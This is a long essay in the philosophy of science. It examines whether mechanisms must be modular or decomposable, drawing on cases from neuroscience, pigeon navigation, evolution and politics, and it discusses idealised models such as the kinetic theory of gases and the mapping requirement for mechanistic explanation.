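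Boone's most detailed case is a 2005 study by Swensen and Bean of Purkinje cells, large nerve cells in a part of the brain that helps control movement. These cells fire in bursts, which depend on sodium flowing in. When Swensen and Bean used a drug to block some of the sodium channels, the cells kept bursting. With less sodium flowing in, the voltage changed differently during each spike, and roughly half as much potassium flowed out. The drop in potassium flowing out largely offset the drop in sodium flowing in. This result is fully compatible with modularity, because the potassium channels responded to the changed voltage by the same rules as before.

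Swensen and Bean also studied mice born without the gene for one type of sodium channel. Their Purkinje cells fired in bursts too, but this time because more calcium flowed into them and a potassium current that calcium normally switches on had become less responsive to calcium. Boone counts this as modular as well, because the changes were effects of the missing gene, but this is less convincing. Modularity allows an intervention to change other variables, but removing the gene seems to have changed the *relation* between calcium and the potassium current. One could treat the responsiveness as a further variable with its own equation, but researchers have not yet established that equation. Boone allows that a system may be modular only on a particular timescale, which seems the right way to describe these cells.

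The knockout results therefore don't show that reorganisation is common. But what belongs in the definition depends on what we would say about a network that did reorganise. Before anyone removed a gene, the network's genes interacted in particular ways and produced the trait. It would be odd to deny that the trait had a mechanism then because removing a gene would have made the network reorganise. A biologist would want to know how the original network worked, how the new one works, and how the first turned into the second.

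Woodward's own later view also fits poorly with requiring modularity in the definition. By 2013, he held that modularity is a feature of representations and comes in degrees. For instance, a description of the brain in terms of "emotion" and "judgement" might be far from modular, while one of the same brain in terms of individual neurons might be more so. Glennan was defining something that exists whether or not anyone describes it, and such a definition cannot easily include a property that changes with the description. Woodward called explanations "more mechanical" or less so depending partly on how modular they were, but he described this choice of words as largely a convention.

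### Decomposability as an alternative

Daniel Steel proposed a weaker form of modularity in 2008 as part of a probabilistic analysis of mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this form follows directly from Simon's idea of near-decomposability. Such a condition allows entangled relations within a cluster, as long as the cluster is largely independent of its surroundings. The box with a strip in each pair would probably qualify, since trimming one strip lowers the voltage of the other pair by only about 2%.

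Requiring Simon's pattern is more realistic than requiring every relation to be separately changeable, and it would accommodate many organs and cells. But requiring it among a mechanism's own parts would exclude the box with 12 separate dials and equal gains. An engineer can remove each of the box's amplifiers, test it on a bench, and then work out from the wiring why all four settle at 2.5 volts. That seems to be a complete mechanistic explanation of those voltages.

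A cut-off would also be hard to place. Starting from the box with two strong pairs, the engineer could gradually turn down the strong gains and turn up the weak ones until all 12 were equal. In the right proportion, these changes would keep all four amplifiers at 2.5 volts. The same parts would be doing the same kind of thing at every stage, and the box would seem to contain a mechanism for those voltages at every setting.

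A defender of the requirement could reply that each amplifier is a cluster of smaller components with strong links between them. Simon's condition would then apply to the inside of each part rather than to how the parts are grouped. This makes the requirement more plausible, but it also means the requirement adds less to the definition, because strong internal links are much of what makes an amplifier one thing. Calling something a part may therefore already imply some decomposability.

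Even this weak requirement may not always hold, because New Mechanists allow a part to be spread throughout a system. Such a part could interact with its surroundings as strongly as its own pieces interact with each other, yet still make an identifiable contribution to the phenomenon, which is all that some philosophers require of a part.

Decomposability is more useful as a matter of degree, because it can help us choose between ways of dividing the same mechanism. For instance, it gives us a reason not to divide a muscle into one-millimetre cubes. The cubes cut across the muscle's long cells, so many of the strongest links run between cubes. If we divide the muscle into cells, more of those links fall inside the parts. We can therefore prefer that division without claiming that a muscle has a mechanism only because it divides so neatly.

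### Having a mechanism and being able to find it

Both conditions matter much more in research than in the definition. Woodward describes how Eric Davidson and colleagues mapped the network of genes that guides early development in sea urchins. They disrupted the genes and signals in the network one at a time and recorded which other genes became more or less active. To draw conclusions about a normal embryo from these results, they had to assume that the remaining genes kept responding in the same way.

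Modularity can also be worth designing for. Cartwright notes that engineers sometimes make each cause in a machine depend on its own part. This tends to make the machine larger and more complicated, but makes it easier to tell which part has failed. The radar project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War apparently demanded modularity, among other things, because the sets would have to work in isolated places. Engineers would not need to demand modularity if machines could not work without it.

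Near-decomposability also helps by limiting how much a researcher has to study at once. Suppose she examines amplifiers 1 and 2 and overlooks the other two. In the box with two strong pairs, she will calculate that they settle at about 2.38 volts, only 5% below the true figure. In the box with equal gains, she will calculate 1.25 volts, half the true figure, and turning the dials separately won't help her until she notices the other amplifiers.

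A system can lack both advantages and still have a mechanism. Suppose someone seals the box in which one strip sets all 12 gains, so that a researcher can read the voltages but can adjust only the strip. When she trims it to half its width, all four voltages fall from 2.5 to about 1.43. She can't tell from this whether the amplifiers affect one another or the strip acts on each of them separately. The engineer who built the box knows that each amplifier feeds the other three and can calculate the new voltage from that. The box contains this mechanism even though the researcher can't describe it.

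## How decomposability varies across phenomena and sciences

The navigation system of homing pigeons is among the easier systems to divide into parts. A pigeon released in an unfamiliar place usually sets off roughly towards home. It seems to need something like a map to work out that home is, say, to the south, and something like a compass to find south. Through experiments, researchers have distinguished two parts of the compass that work largely separately.

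One part uses the sun, which moves across the sky by about 15 degrees an hour on average, so the bird also has to know the time. Researchers can mislead it by keeping it in a room where the lights go on and off six hours early, which moves its internal clock forward by six hours. Suppose home lies to the west and they release the bird at six in the morning, when the sun is in the east. By the bird's internal clock it is noon, when the sun should be in the south. It therefore mistakes east for south and flies south when trying to fly west, an error of 6 × 15 = 90 degrees to the left.

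Alexander and Keeton, in *Clock-Shifting Effect on Initial Orientation of Pigeons*, reported seven clock-shift tests on clear days. In every test, the shifted birds' average direction was to the left of that of birds on normal time, by between 33 and 137 degrees, with a mean of 83. The shifted birds had spent part of each day in an outdoor aviary with a clear view of the sun. This did not correct their error, so they seem to use the sun's compass direction and ignore its height.

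Clock-shifted pigeons set off towards home as usual under heavy cloud, so they must have another compass besides the sun. In the early 1970s William Keeton attached small magnets to pigeons and found that the magnets disoriented them on overcast days but had little effect on sunny ones. Walcott concludes in *Multimodal Orientation and Navigation in Homing Pigeons* that experienced pigeons prefer the sun and switch to magnetic cues only when they can't use the sun. A researcher who had tested magnets only in sunshine would probably have concluded that magnetism played no part.

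The separation isn't perfect. *Homing Pigeons Respond to Time-Compensated Solar Cues* reports that in many experiments, clock-shifted birds turned less than the sun compass alone would predict. Researchers usually explain this as a compromise between the sun and other cues, such as landmarks or the magnetic compass.

The map has been much harder to divide. *Distant Landmarks Used for Navigation by Homing Pigeons* describes birds released above fog, with no landmarks in view. They could still sense the Earth's magnetic field but did not consistently head home, so they apparently had a working compass but no way of telling where they were. Researchers still disagree about which senses supply the map, partly because pigeons use several cues. We can explain how a pigeon keeps to a direction by describing two fairly separate parts, but we can't yet do the same for how it knows which direction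 to take.

### Parts that repair each other or readjust

The two halves of a mouse's brain are more closely connected than the pigeon's compasses. In one kind of experiment, a mouse learns from a signal whether to lick left or right, but has to wait briefly before licking. While it waits, nerve cells in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, show activity in both hemispheres that predicts which way it will lick. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible explanations. Each hemisphere might sustain its own activity, the two might hold copies of the same plan, or each might depend on the other.

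Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence the cells for part of the wait. When they silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. The intact hemisphere had evidently restored the silenced one. Li and colleagues also cut the band of fibres that joins the hemispheres and found that each could still maintain the activity by itself.

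The premotor cortex therefore divides well into hemispheres when the phenomenon is holding a plan in mind, which either hemisphere can do alone, but badly when it is recovering from a disturbance, which takes both hemispheres and the link between them. The link also carries more specific information than Simon's model of weak links would suggest. In his building, a room responds only to the average temperature next door, but the silenced hemisphere recovered the activity for a particular movement.

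In songbirds, a part can also change how it works after it loses its input from another. An adult male zebra finch sings nearly the same song every time. A region of its brain called HVC is thought to generate the timing of the song, and a smaller region called Nif sends signals to HVC. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared two ways of removing Nif's contribution:

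- **Permanent damage.** They destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds started to sing again two days later, and their songs were much as before.
- **Temporary silencing.** They injected Nif in five birds with a drug that silences nerve cells. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young finches. The same dose slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

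If Nif supplied part of the song, permanent damage should have been at least as harmful as the drug. To find out why it wasn't, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost most of it, activity in HVC fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. The birds began to sing again after a little over an hour on average. Some of their first songs were badly distorted, but by the second day their songs were normal again. The birds had not needed to practise, so they had not simply relearned the song.

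Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's cells compensated for the lost input, perhaps by becoming easier to activate. A computer model of HVC recovered similarly when its cells adjusted in this way, although other explanations remain possible. On this account, the circuit is modular over a few minutes, because HVC still follows its usual rules when it loses some of its input. Over a day or two it is not modular, because the loss of Nif changes how HVC responds to its remaining input.

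Otchy and colleagues found a similar pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. A drug that silenced the motor cortex ruined one rat's timing. They later destroyed the same region in that rat, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before. They call a region "permissive" if other regions need its activity to work but get none of the necessary information from it. Nif seems to be permissive for adult song, although it is important when a young bird learns to sing.

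These results make it hard to say whether Nif belongs to the mechanism of adult song. It passes Craver's test while the drug is working, because silencing it changes the song, but by the second day after permanent damage, its loss has no detectable effect. A reasonable answer, based on Glennan's view that mechanisms exist at particular times, is that Nif was part of the mechanism that produced the song before the damage, and a different mechanism without Nif produced it afterwards. Another experiment supports the idea that circuits that work differently can produce the same song. *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* describes finches whose songs recovered after researchers had blocked the inhibitory cells in HVC. Even after the songs had fully recovered, HVC remained less active than normal and the region it signals to remained more active.

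### A mechanism that extends beyond the cell

Some mechanisms are hard to divide because they include more than the thing whose behaviour we want to explain. In 2015 the philosopher Michael Anderson discussed the starburst amacrine cell, a retinal cell with branches in all directions. Each branch releases its chemical signal when an image moves from the centre of the cell towards the branch's tip, but not when it moves the other way.

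Calcium channels within the branch help produce this preference, but neighbouring cells contribute too. Suppose a branch points right and overlaps a neighbour's branch that points left. An image moving left travels inwards along the first branch but outwards along the neighbour's, so the neighbour responds and inhibits the first branch. When researchers used drugs to block such inhibition, the branches still preferred outward motion, so a branch has some preference of its own, which its neighbours strengthen.

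Certain ganglion cells, which receive signals from the starburst cells, also respond to motion in only one direction, but they seem to have no such preference of their own. When researchers removed the starburst cells, the ganglion cells lost their preference completely. So a researcher could learn something about direction preference by studying a starburst branch alone, but apparently not by studying one of these ganglion cells alone.

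Anderson argued that the usual account of mechanisms, which explains what a thing does by the parts inside it, doesn't fit the starburst branch, because the neighbouring cells that influence the branch's response are outside it. He also rejected treating the whole network as the system, because the network responds to motion in every direction rather than preferring one. He proposed that the neighbours act as an "enabling constraint", meaning that they make some of the branch's possible responses more likely than others. In a commentary, Axel Kohler replied that philosophers could handle such cases with their existing tools by attributing the relevant properties to distributed networks.

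The starburst cell is a problem for Craver's original test, which requires a component to lie within the system whose behaviour we are explaining. It is less of a problem for Glennan's definition, which requires only that the parts be responsible for the phenomenon. The neighbouring cells are partly responsible for the branch's preference, so they can belong to its mechanism even though they lie outside the branch.

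### Orderly mechanisms, evolution and politics

Parts can also be easy to study separately without having distinct jobs. In 2014 the philosopher Arnon Levy called a mechanism "orderly" if its components play different roles and do so because of their local relations to other components. A clock is orderly because each wheel has its own job and does it by meshing with particular neighbours. A gas is not orderly, but it still counts as a mechanism under Glennan's definition.

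In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein illustrates how systems differ by imagining their parts swapped. A nerve cell could not signal if its ion channels changed places with the chemicals it releases, but a fluid would flow the same way if its molecules changed places with each other. Philosophers disagree about whether something with interchangeable parts counts as a mechanism.

Natural selection is a disputed case. In 2005 Robert Skipper and Roberta Millstein argued that it didn't fit the definitions of a mechanism proposed by Glennan and by Machamer and colleagues. The 1977 drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major shows why. Small, soft seeds became scarce, and most of the island's medium ground finches died. Birds with deeper beaks survived more often because they could crack the large, hard seeds that remained. They passed this trait on, so the next generation had deeper beaks on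 average.

Unlike the parts of a clock, the finches and seeds have no fixed arrangement, and a bird with a deep beak may still die by bad luck. These facts count against definitions that require stable organisation or regular behaviour. Glennan's minimal definition requires neither, and the outcome depended on how the birds' beaks compared with the available seeds. Selection during the drought therefore seems to qualify as a mechanism.

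Selection among the finches is also fairly decomposable, because a biologist can measure which seeds one finch can crack without knowing much about the others. This isn't true of all natural selection. In Lake Tanganyika, some fish feed on the scales of other fish and have mouths that bend to the left or to the right, so each attacks its prey from one side. Prey tend to guard the side that is attacked more often, which gives the rarer type of attacker an advantage. A biologist can't tell by studying one fish whether a left-bending mouth is an advantage, because that depends on how many other fish have one.

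Political scientists have more difficulty explaining the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies rarely if ever go to war with one another. The proposed mechanisms have parts such as voters, leaders and legislatures. In one, voters punish leaders who start costly wars. In another, leaders who are used to compromise at home expect other democracies to compromise too.

Nobody can run an experiment on whole countries, but researchers can test some of the links. In 2013 Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published surveys in which they described a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked people whether they would support an attack on it. Americans and Britons were less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy when the rest of the description was the same. This is good evidence about voters' attitudes, but a leader might ignore those attitudes or change them.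 In 2003 the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued that several of the proposed links often fail. He pointed out, for example, that the United States helped undermine elected governments during the Cold War.

Another difficulty is that democracies often fight non-democracies. If voters' dislike of war were enough to explain the peace between democracies, it should prevent many of those wars too. The same voters and legislatures seem to restrain a leader in disputes with democracies but not in disputes with other countries, so we can't say what they contribute without knowing who the opponent is.

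### When a part's job depends on context

Some philosophers think that this sort of dependence rules out mechanistic explanation. Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that mechanistic explanation depends on dividing a system's behaviour into activities and assigning these to particular parts. They think that some successful explanations in neuroscience do neither. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, calls their argument a holist inference and traces its steps:

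1. In a complex system, what a part does depends on the context, on its changing interactions with other parts, and on the structure of the network around it.
2. It follows that we can't divide the system's behaviour among its parts.
3. Mechanistic explanation requires such a division.
4. We therefore need another kind of explanation, such as equations for the system as a whole or a description of the network's overall shape.

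Burnston accepts that many brain systems are complex in this way and that mechanistic explanation requires decomposition. But he doesn't think a system's complexity implies that decomposition fails. That inference assumes what he calls atomism, the view that we should be able to specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system. He proposes contextualism instead, which allows a part to have different functions in different contexts. On this view, a brain is decomposable if we can say what each area does in a given context, and if areas differ in how their functions change across contexts.

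His main example is MT, an area of the brain involved in vision. Textbooks usually describe its function as processing motion, but its cells also respond to depth. In one study, 94% of MT cells responded selectively to both, so researchers can't divide the area into a part for motion and a part for depth. Electrically stimulating MT can also change an animal's judgements of depth, which suggests that the animal uses the depth information. MT therefore has at least two functions, but we can still distinguish it from other visual areas, which respond to different features in different contexts.

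In 2012, Ryan Canolty and colleagues reported another example, from the motor cortex. They recorded from monkeys that either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor by controlling their brain activity. The same cells contributed to both tasks, but their firing was related to a background electrical rhythm differently in each, and each pattern returned when the monkey repeated the task. This fits Burnston's view, because the cells' contribution changed reliably with the task. But the recordings alone don't show that the rhythm *caused* the cells to work differently.

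Burnston also discusses the philosopher Charles Rathkopf's argument that the overall pattern of a large network can explain its behaviour when the individual parts can't. One of his examples is betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest routes between other points pass through a given point. Andrew Watrous and colleagues used this measure to study memory. People drove a passenger between shops in a virtual town and later recalled either which shops were close together or which they had visited first. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, was highly central to the network in both tasks. Regions in the network were synchronised at 1 to 4 cycles per second when people recalled distances and at 7 to 10 when they recalled order.

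The researchers still decomposed the network. They proposed that the medial temporal lobe sets the appropriate rhythm and that other areas reactivate the particular memories. A measure of the whole network helped them decide what one of its parts might do. Burnston acknowledges that the studies he relies on are mostly correlational, but he also cites more direct evidence. Mice became worse at forming memories when researchers disrupted the synchrony between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex.

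As Hochstein reports, Silberstein argued in 2021 that New Mechanists face a dilemma, and his argument applies to any weakening of decomposition. If New Mechanists insist on dividing the brain into localised parts with their own operations, their account doesn't apply to much of neuroscience. If they drop this requirement, nothing distinguishes mechanistic explanation from causal explanation in general.

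Contextualism seems to escape the dilemma as long as there are not too many contexts. MT responds to depth whether an object is moving or still, so what researchers learn about depth with still objects helps them predict what MT will do with moving ones. If its function changed with every small change in the task, they could record what it did in each task, but this would not help them predict what it would do in the next. Researchers therefore have to determine how useful contextualism is for each brain area separately. Cell biologists already work in a similar way. *Constraint-based reasoning in cell biology* (2024) describes a strategy of "guided decomposition", in which they define what molecules do in relation to the natural boundaries of the cell, because molecules removed from that setting may lose their biological function.

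The holist inference is even weaker as an argument against Glennan's definition, because the definition doesn't require a part to do the same thing in every context. When a monkey reaches for a target, the cells in its motor cortex are part of the mechanism of reaching, even though they do something else when the monkey moves a cursor.

### When the details of the parts matter less

Woodward largely agreed with Dupré that many biological systems are unlike machines, and his reasons went beyond failures of modularity. In a simple machine, the individual links are usually more stable than the behaviour of the whole. He described a contraption in which turning the handle of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book, through falling balls, strings and a mousetrap. Cutting any string stops the page from turning, but most of the individual steps would still work. In living things,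 the behaviour of the whole can be more stable than the links. The finches' songs, for instance, survived the permanent loss of the link between Nif and HVC.

Machines also tend to be finely tuned, meaning that what they do depends heavily on the properties and arrangement of their parts. Woodward contrasted this with how bacteria adjust to chemicals that attract them. When the concentration of an attractant rises, a bacterium changes how it swims, but gradually returns to its earlier pattern even if the concentration stays high. In one model, the bacterium returns to that pattern only if several quantities balance precisely, including the amount of the enzyme CheR. In a rival model by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, it does so for a wide range of CheR amounts.

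A simplified version of the second model shows why. The attractant makes some of the cell's receptors inactive, and small chemical tags called methyl groups make them active again. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *m*, while another enzyme removes them only from active receptors, at a rate of *r* for each one. If *A* is the number of active receptors, the number of methyl groups stops changing when

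m = r × A, so A = m/r.

If *m* is 10 per second and *r* is 0.1, the cell settles at 100 active receptors. Suppose more attractant reduces this number to 40. The cell now removes only 4 methyl groups per second and still adds 10, so methyl groups build up and reactivate receptors until 100 are active again. The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in the formula. If the cell had twice as much CheR, it would settle at 200 active receptors but still return to that number after each change in attractant.

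Experiments support the second model. Woodward considered it less machine-like because the outcome doesn't depend on a precise amount of CheR, but he noted that it still explains the behaviour in terms of components and stable links between them. So a mechanism can be easy to decompose even if it is far from finely tuned.

Other explanations include even less detail about individual parts. In a 2005 study that Woodward cites, Sui Huang and colleagues tracked the activity of 2,773 genes as cells turned into a more specialised type. They triggered the change in different ways, and the patterns of gene activity diverged at first but later converged as the cells became the same type. Huang and colleagues compared this type to an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on its sides. To explain why the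 cells ended up alike, we need to know which states lead to the attractor more than the path any one cell took.

Ecologists give similar explanations when they argue that some networks of species can survive random extinctions because of their pattern of connections. Such an explanation may not specify which species eat which. Woodward counted these as genuine explanations because they show what would have happened if the pattern had been different. He also thought they could work alongside mechanistic ones, since a network is often an abstract description of many mechanistic links. In his view, mechanistic explanation becomes less promising as a system loses stable links, modularity and fine tuning.

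Dupré's example of the spindle is probably the hardest case to decompose. The spindle is a structure of protein fibres that separates the chromosomes when a cell divides. Many processes help to form it, and if one is disrupted, the others usually still produce a normal spindle. These processes all operate together and constantly modify one another, so a researcher who blocks one will learn little about what it normally contributes. The pigeon's magnetic compass, by contrast, is a backup that takes over when the main process fails. Dupré thought that a spindle forms much as a system settles into an attractor.

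The spindle still has parts whose organised activities are responsible for its formation, so it has a mechanism in Glennan's sense. Some questions about it also have simple answers in terms of those parts. The cancer drug paclitaxel, for example, disrupts the spindle and stops many cells from dividing by binding to the protein fibres and preventing them from shortening normally. But a biologist needs a much broader account of the cell to explain why the spindle survives so many other disturbances.

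## Why models of mechanisms are partial and idealised

To explain how paclitaxel works, a pharmacologist might draw one protein fibre with drug molecules stuck to it. The drawing leaves out nearly all of the many fibres and other proteins in a real spindle, but it can still show correctly why the fibre fails to shorten. The drawing is a model, made for a purpose, of a mechanism in the cell. Psillos and Ioannidis quote a passage in which Glennan claims that most or all natural phenomena depend on mechanisms, and that the chief business of science is to build models of those mechanisms.

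In *Modeling Mechanisms*, Glennan (2005) divided a model of a mechanism into two descriptions, one of what the mechanism does and one of how its parts do it. For a watch, the first might be a graph of the hands' positions through the day. The same graph fits a wind-up watch and a quartz watch, so the second description has to include the spring or the crystal. Following Ronald Giere, Glennan compared models to maps. A railway map can show the stations in the right order but at the wrong distances, and passengers can still use it to find where to change trains.

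In 2022 Glennan and his two co-authors generalised this into the thesis that scientists can discover, describe and explain mechanisms only by building models, which are inevitably partial, abstract, idealised and plural. A partial model covers only some of the mechanism. Abstraction means leaving details out, as the railway map leaves out the streets. Idealisation means putting in something the modeller knows to be false, as when the map shows a winding track as a straight line. Models are plural because scientists make several of the same mechanism. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows two standard ways to draw a mechanism, one with the parts inside the whole and the other with a process running from inputs to outputs.

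New Mechanists disagree about whether a mechanism itself explains a phenomenon or only a representation of the mechanism can. The thesis is compatible with both views, because someone who thinks the repressor itself explains why a bacterium ignores lactose still has to represent the repressor to give that explanation to anyone else.

### A gas in a box

Boyle's law states that if a fixed amount of gas stays at the same temperature, its pressure multiplied by its volume stays the same too. Glennan and his co-authors cite the usual explanation of this law, the kinetic model, as evidence that physics has mechanistic explanations. The model includes everything that the minimal definition asks for:

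- **Parts:** a large number of molecules and a solid container.
- **Activities:** the molecules move in straight lines at constant speed until they collide with each other or with the walls. The collisions lose no energy of motion, and the walls don't move.
- **Organisation:** the molecules are all inside the container, and on average equal numbers move in every direction.

Boyle's law follows in a few steps. Take a cubic box with sides of length L, and suppose that a molecule of mass m bounces back and forth between the left and right walls at speed v. Each time it hits the right wall, its momentum changes from mv to −mv, so it gives the wall a push of 2mv. It returns after a time of 2L/v. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L, and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mv²/L³. The box's volume, V, is L³. If N molecules move in all directions, only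 a third of the average of v² counts towards any one pair of walls, so

PV = ⅓ × N × m × (the average of v²).

The temperature fixes the average of mv², whichever gas is in the box, because lighter molecules move faster. At a constant temperature, nothing on the right-hand side changes, so PV doesn't change either. For one mole of gas, which is about 6 × 10²³ molecules, the right-hand side equals RT, where R is a constant and T is the temperature. This gives the ideal gas law, PV = RT.

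The model abstracts by omitting the molecules' shapes, the atoms they consist of, their positions at any given moment, and what the container is made of. It also includes falsehoods. In its simplest version, the molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, but real molecules take up room and attract each other. Real collisions can also set a molecule spinning, which changes how fast it travels. In the calculation, each molecule crosses the box undisturbed, but in a one-litre box holding a mole of carbon dioxide, a real molecule travels only a few billionths of a metre before it hits another. The calculation still works reasonably well because colliding molecules pass their momentum on to each other, so the walls receive much the same total push.

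In 1873 the physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected for size and attraction. For one mole, his equation is

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V².

The constant b accounts for the room the molecules take up. The last term reduces the pressure because the rest of the gas pulls back on molecules near a wall. For carbon dioxide, with volume in litres and pressure in atmospheres, b is about 0.043 and a is about 3.59. For one litre at 300 K (about 27 °C), the ideal law gives about 24.6 atmospheres. Allowing for size raises this to 25.7, and allowing for attraction takes off 3.6, leaving about 22.1. The real pressure is a little under 22, so van der Waals's equation is also an idealisation.

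| One mole of carbon dioxide | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 litres at 300 K | 0.985 atmospheres | 0.981 atmospheres |
| 2 litres at 300 K | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| 1 litre at 300 K | 24.6 | 22.1 |
| 1 litre at 1,000 K | 82.1 | 82.1 |

The two equations differ by about 11% at one litre and 300 K, but by less than half of 1% at 25 litres. Even at one litre, the idealised model explains why squeezing a gas raises its pressure, which is that molecules in a smaller box hit the walls more often. It also explains why all thin gases obey nearly the same law, since the derivation doesn't depend on what the molecules are made of. But it can't explain why carbon dioxide at 300 K begins to condense at about 66 atmospheres, because molecules that didn't attract each other would never form a liquid at any pressure. A model can therefore leave out attraction with little harm when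 it is used to explain the pressure of a thin gas, but not when it is used to explain condensation.

### The mapping requirement

The ideal gas law and the kinetic model give the same pressures, but only the kinetic model describes any parts. In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a requirement, intended for neuroscience, that distinguishes these two kinds of model. The variables in a successful explanatory model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisation in the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. The kinetic model at least roughly meets this requirement, because N, m and v stand for the number, mass and speed of real molecules, and the equation reflects how their collisions push on the walls.

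Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate the purpose of the mapping requirement with the example of Anna, who warms a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law helps explain why the balloon pops, because it describes how raising the temperature affects the gas, but it can't explain why gases expand as they warm, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Siegel and Craver compare using the law in this second way to explaining a sleeping pill's effect by its "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. They apply the mapping requirement only to constitutive explanations. Woodward and Michael Rescorla had objected that New Mechanists must deny that laws like this one explain anything, and the distinction between explaining the pop and explaining why gases expand seems to answer them.

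It is harder to say whether the requirement excludes Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve signal. Their equations, published in 1952 before anyone had identified an ion channel, accurately predict how a nerve cell's voltage rises and falls. Their formula for the flow of potassium raises a quantity, n, to the fourth power. They chose that power because it fitted their measurements well enough, and remarked that a fifth or sixth might have fitted better but wasn't worth the complication. Craver has argued that the model is deficient as an explanation because it reveals too little about the molecules. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement*, replies that the omission is deliberate, and that the model explains what the whole cell does as the combined result of many small events.

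Both positions seem partly right. We can explain the pressure of a gas by the combined effect of many collisions without describing any particular collision, and Hodgkin and Huxley could likewise explain the nerve signal by the combined currents through the membrane. But the fourth power of n in their equations only describes the rate at which the membrane lets potassium through, and doesn't explain why it has that rate.

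The philosopher Lauren Ross argues that some models in neuroscience explain without meeting the mapping requirement. Mathematicians can sometimes reduce detailed models of many different nerve cells to one simple model, whose variables need not correspond to particular components. The reduction shows why cells with different molecules behave alike. Kaplan and Craver could reply that the explanation includes more than the simple model, because the reduction starts from detailed models whose variables do correspond to components. Even so, we can understand why the cells behave alike only after discarding most of those details.

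### Is more detail always better?

If a model explains by mapping onto a mechanism, it seems to follow that a model that maps onto more of the mechanism explains more. Mazviita Chirimuuta named this the "more details better" principle, and several critics attributed it to Craver and Kaplan. On this principle, a list of the position and speed of every molecule in a gas would explain Boyle's law better than the short derivation does. The critics had some grounds for this attribution, because Craver and Lindley Darden had described discovery as filling in a "mechanism sketch" until it is complete, which suggests that each mechanism has one best description.

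Craver and Kaplan answered in 2020 that only relevant details improve an explanation and that irrelevant ones make it worse. *The requirements of mechanistic explanation* illustrates this standard with a car. An ideal account of how the car accelerates includes the engine and fuel tank but leaves out the mud-flaps and windscreen wipers. Craver and Kaplan added that relevance depends on a contrast. A scientist asks why one thing happens *rather than* another, and the relevant details are those that make the difference.

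Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, describe a procedure for finding such details, which Krickel had worked out with Matej Kohár. Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know why the voltage in a certain nerve cell peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher. In principle, she would take four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism of this cell's signal.
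2. Identify all the mechanisms that would produce a higher peak.
3. Among these, find the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between that one and the actual mechanism, keeping only those that all the mechanisms with higher peaks share.

The final list is the explanation, and it can be quite abstract because it leaves out anything that varies among the mechanisms with higher peaks. Krickel and colleagues admit that real research is much messier.

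Whether a model of a gas is good enough also depends on which contrast we want to explain. According to van der Waals's equation, halving the volume of a mole of carbon dioxide from two litres to one at 300 K raises the pressure from 11.7 to 22.1 atmospheres. The ideal model is enough to explain why the pressure nearly doubles rather than staying the same, since it includes the fact that the molecules hit the walls about twice as often. Explaining why the pressure doesn't *quite* double requires mentioning the attraction between molecules, which the ideal model leaves out.

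This reply deals with omissions better than with falsehoods. A model whose molecules have no size is false about their size as well as incomplete. Michael Strevens has suggested that modellers use such idealisations to mark what makes no difference. On his view, a physicist who sets the size to zero conveys that size is irrelevant to Boyle's law, which is nearly true for a thin gas.

Glennan accepted the mapping requirement in 2017, and Polger doubts that he can avoid the conclusion that more detail is better. As Polger states the requirement, a model is explanatory *to the extent* that its components and dependencies map onto real ones, so it is hard to see how a fuller mapping could fail to improve the model. Glennan also denied that partial models are "imperfect approximations of an ideal model". He held that abstraction and idealisation separate the principal causes from the secondary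 ones and make models more general. Polger asks why this would make a model explain better, and not just make it quicker to calculate with, and whether New Mechanists have their own argument for this or have borrowed one.

Siegel and Craver's reading removes part of the problem by making the requirement a threshold. A model has to reveal *something* about the underlying mechanism to count as a constitutive explanation, but the requirement doesn't rank the models that do. Glennan could accept this, but he would still need a reason to prefer the less detailed of two models that meet the requirement. The derivation of Boyle's law provides one, because it shows that the law would hold just as well for a thin gas of a different kind. A list of carbon dioxide molecules would not show this on its own, and it belongs in the explanation because it is information about what the pressure depends on.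 But this argument relies on Woodward's idea that explanations show what would happen if things were different, so Polger is probably right that New Mechanists have borrowed that idea.

Craver seems to keep the ideal of a complete explanation, which Glennan rejected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that more detail is always better but accepts that there could be an "ideally complete" explanation, which would often be too unwieldy to use. On that view, scientists leave out relevant details for good practical reasons, but their models fall short of the ideal when they do.

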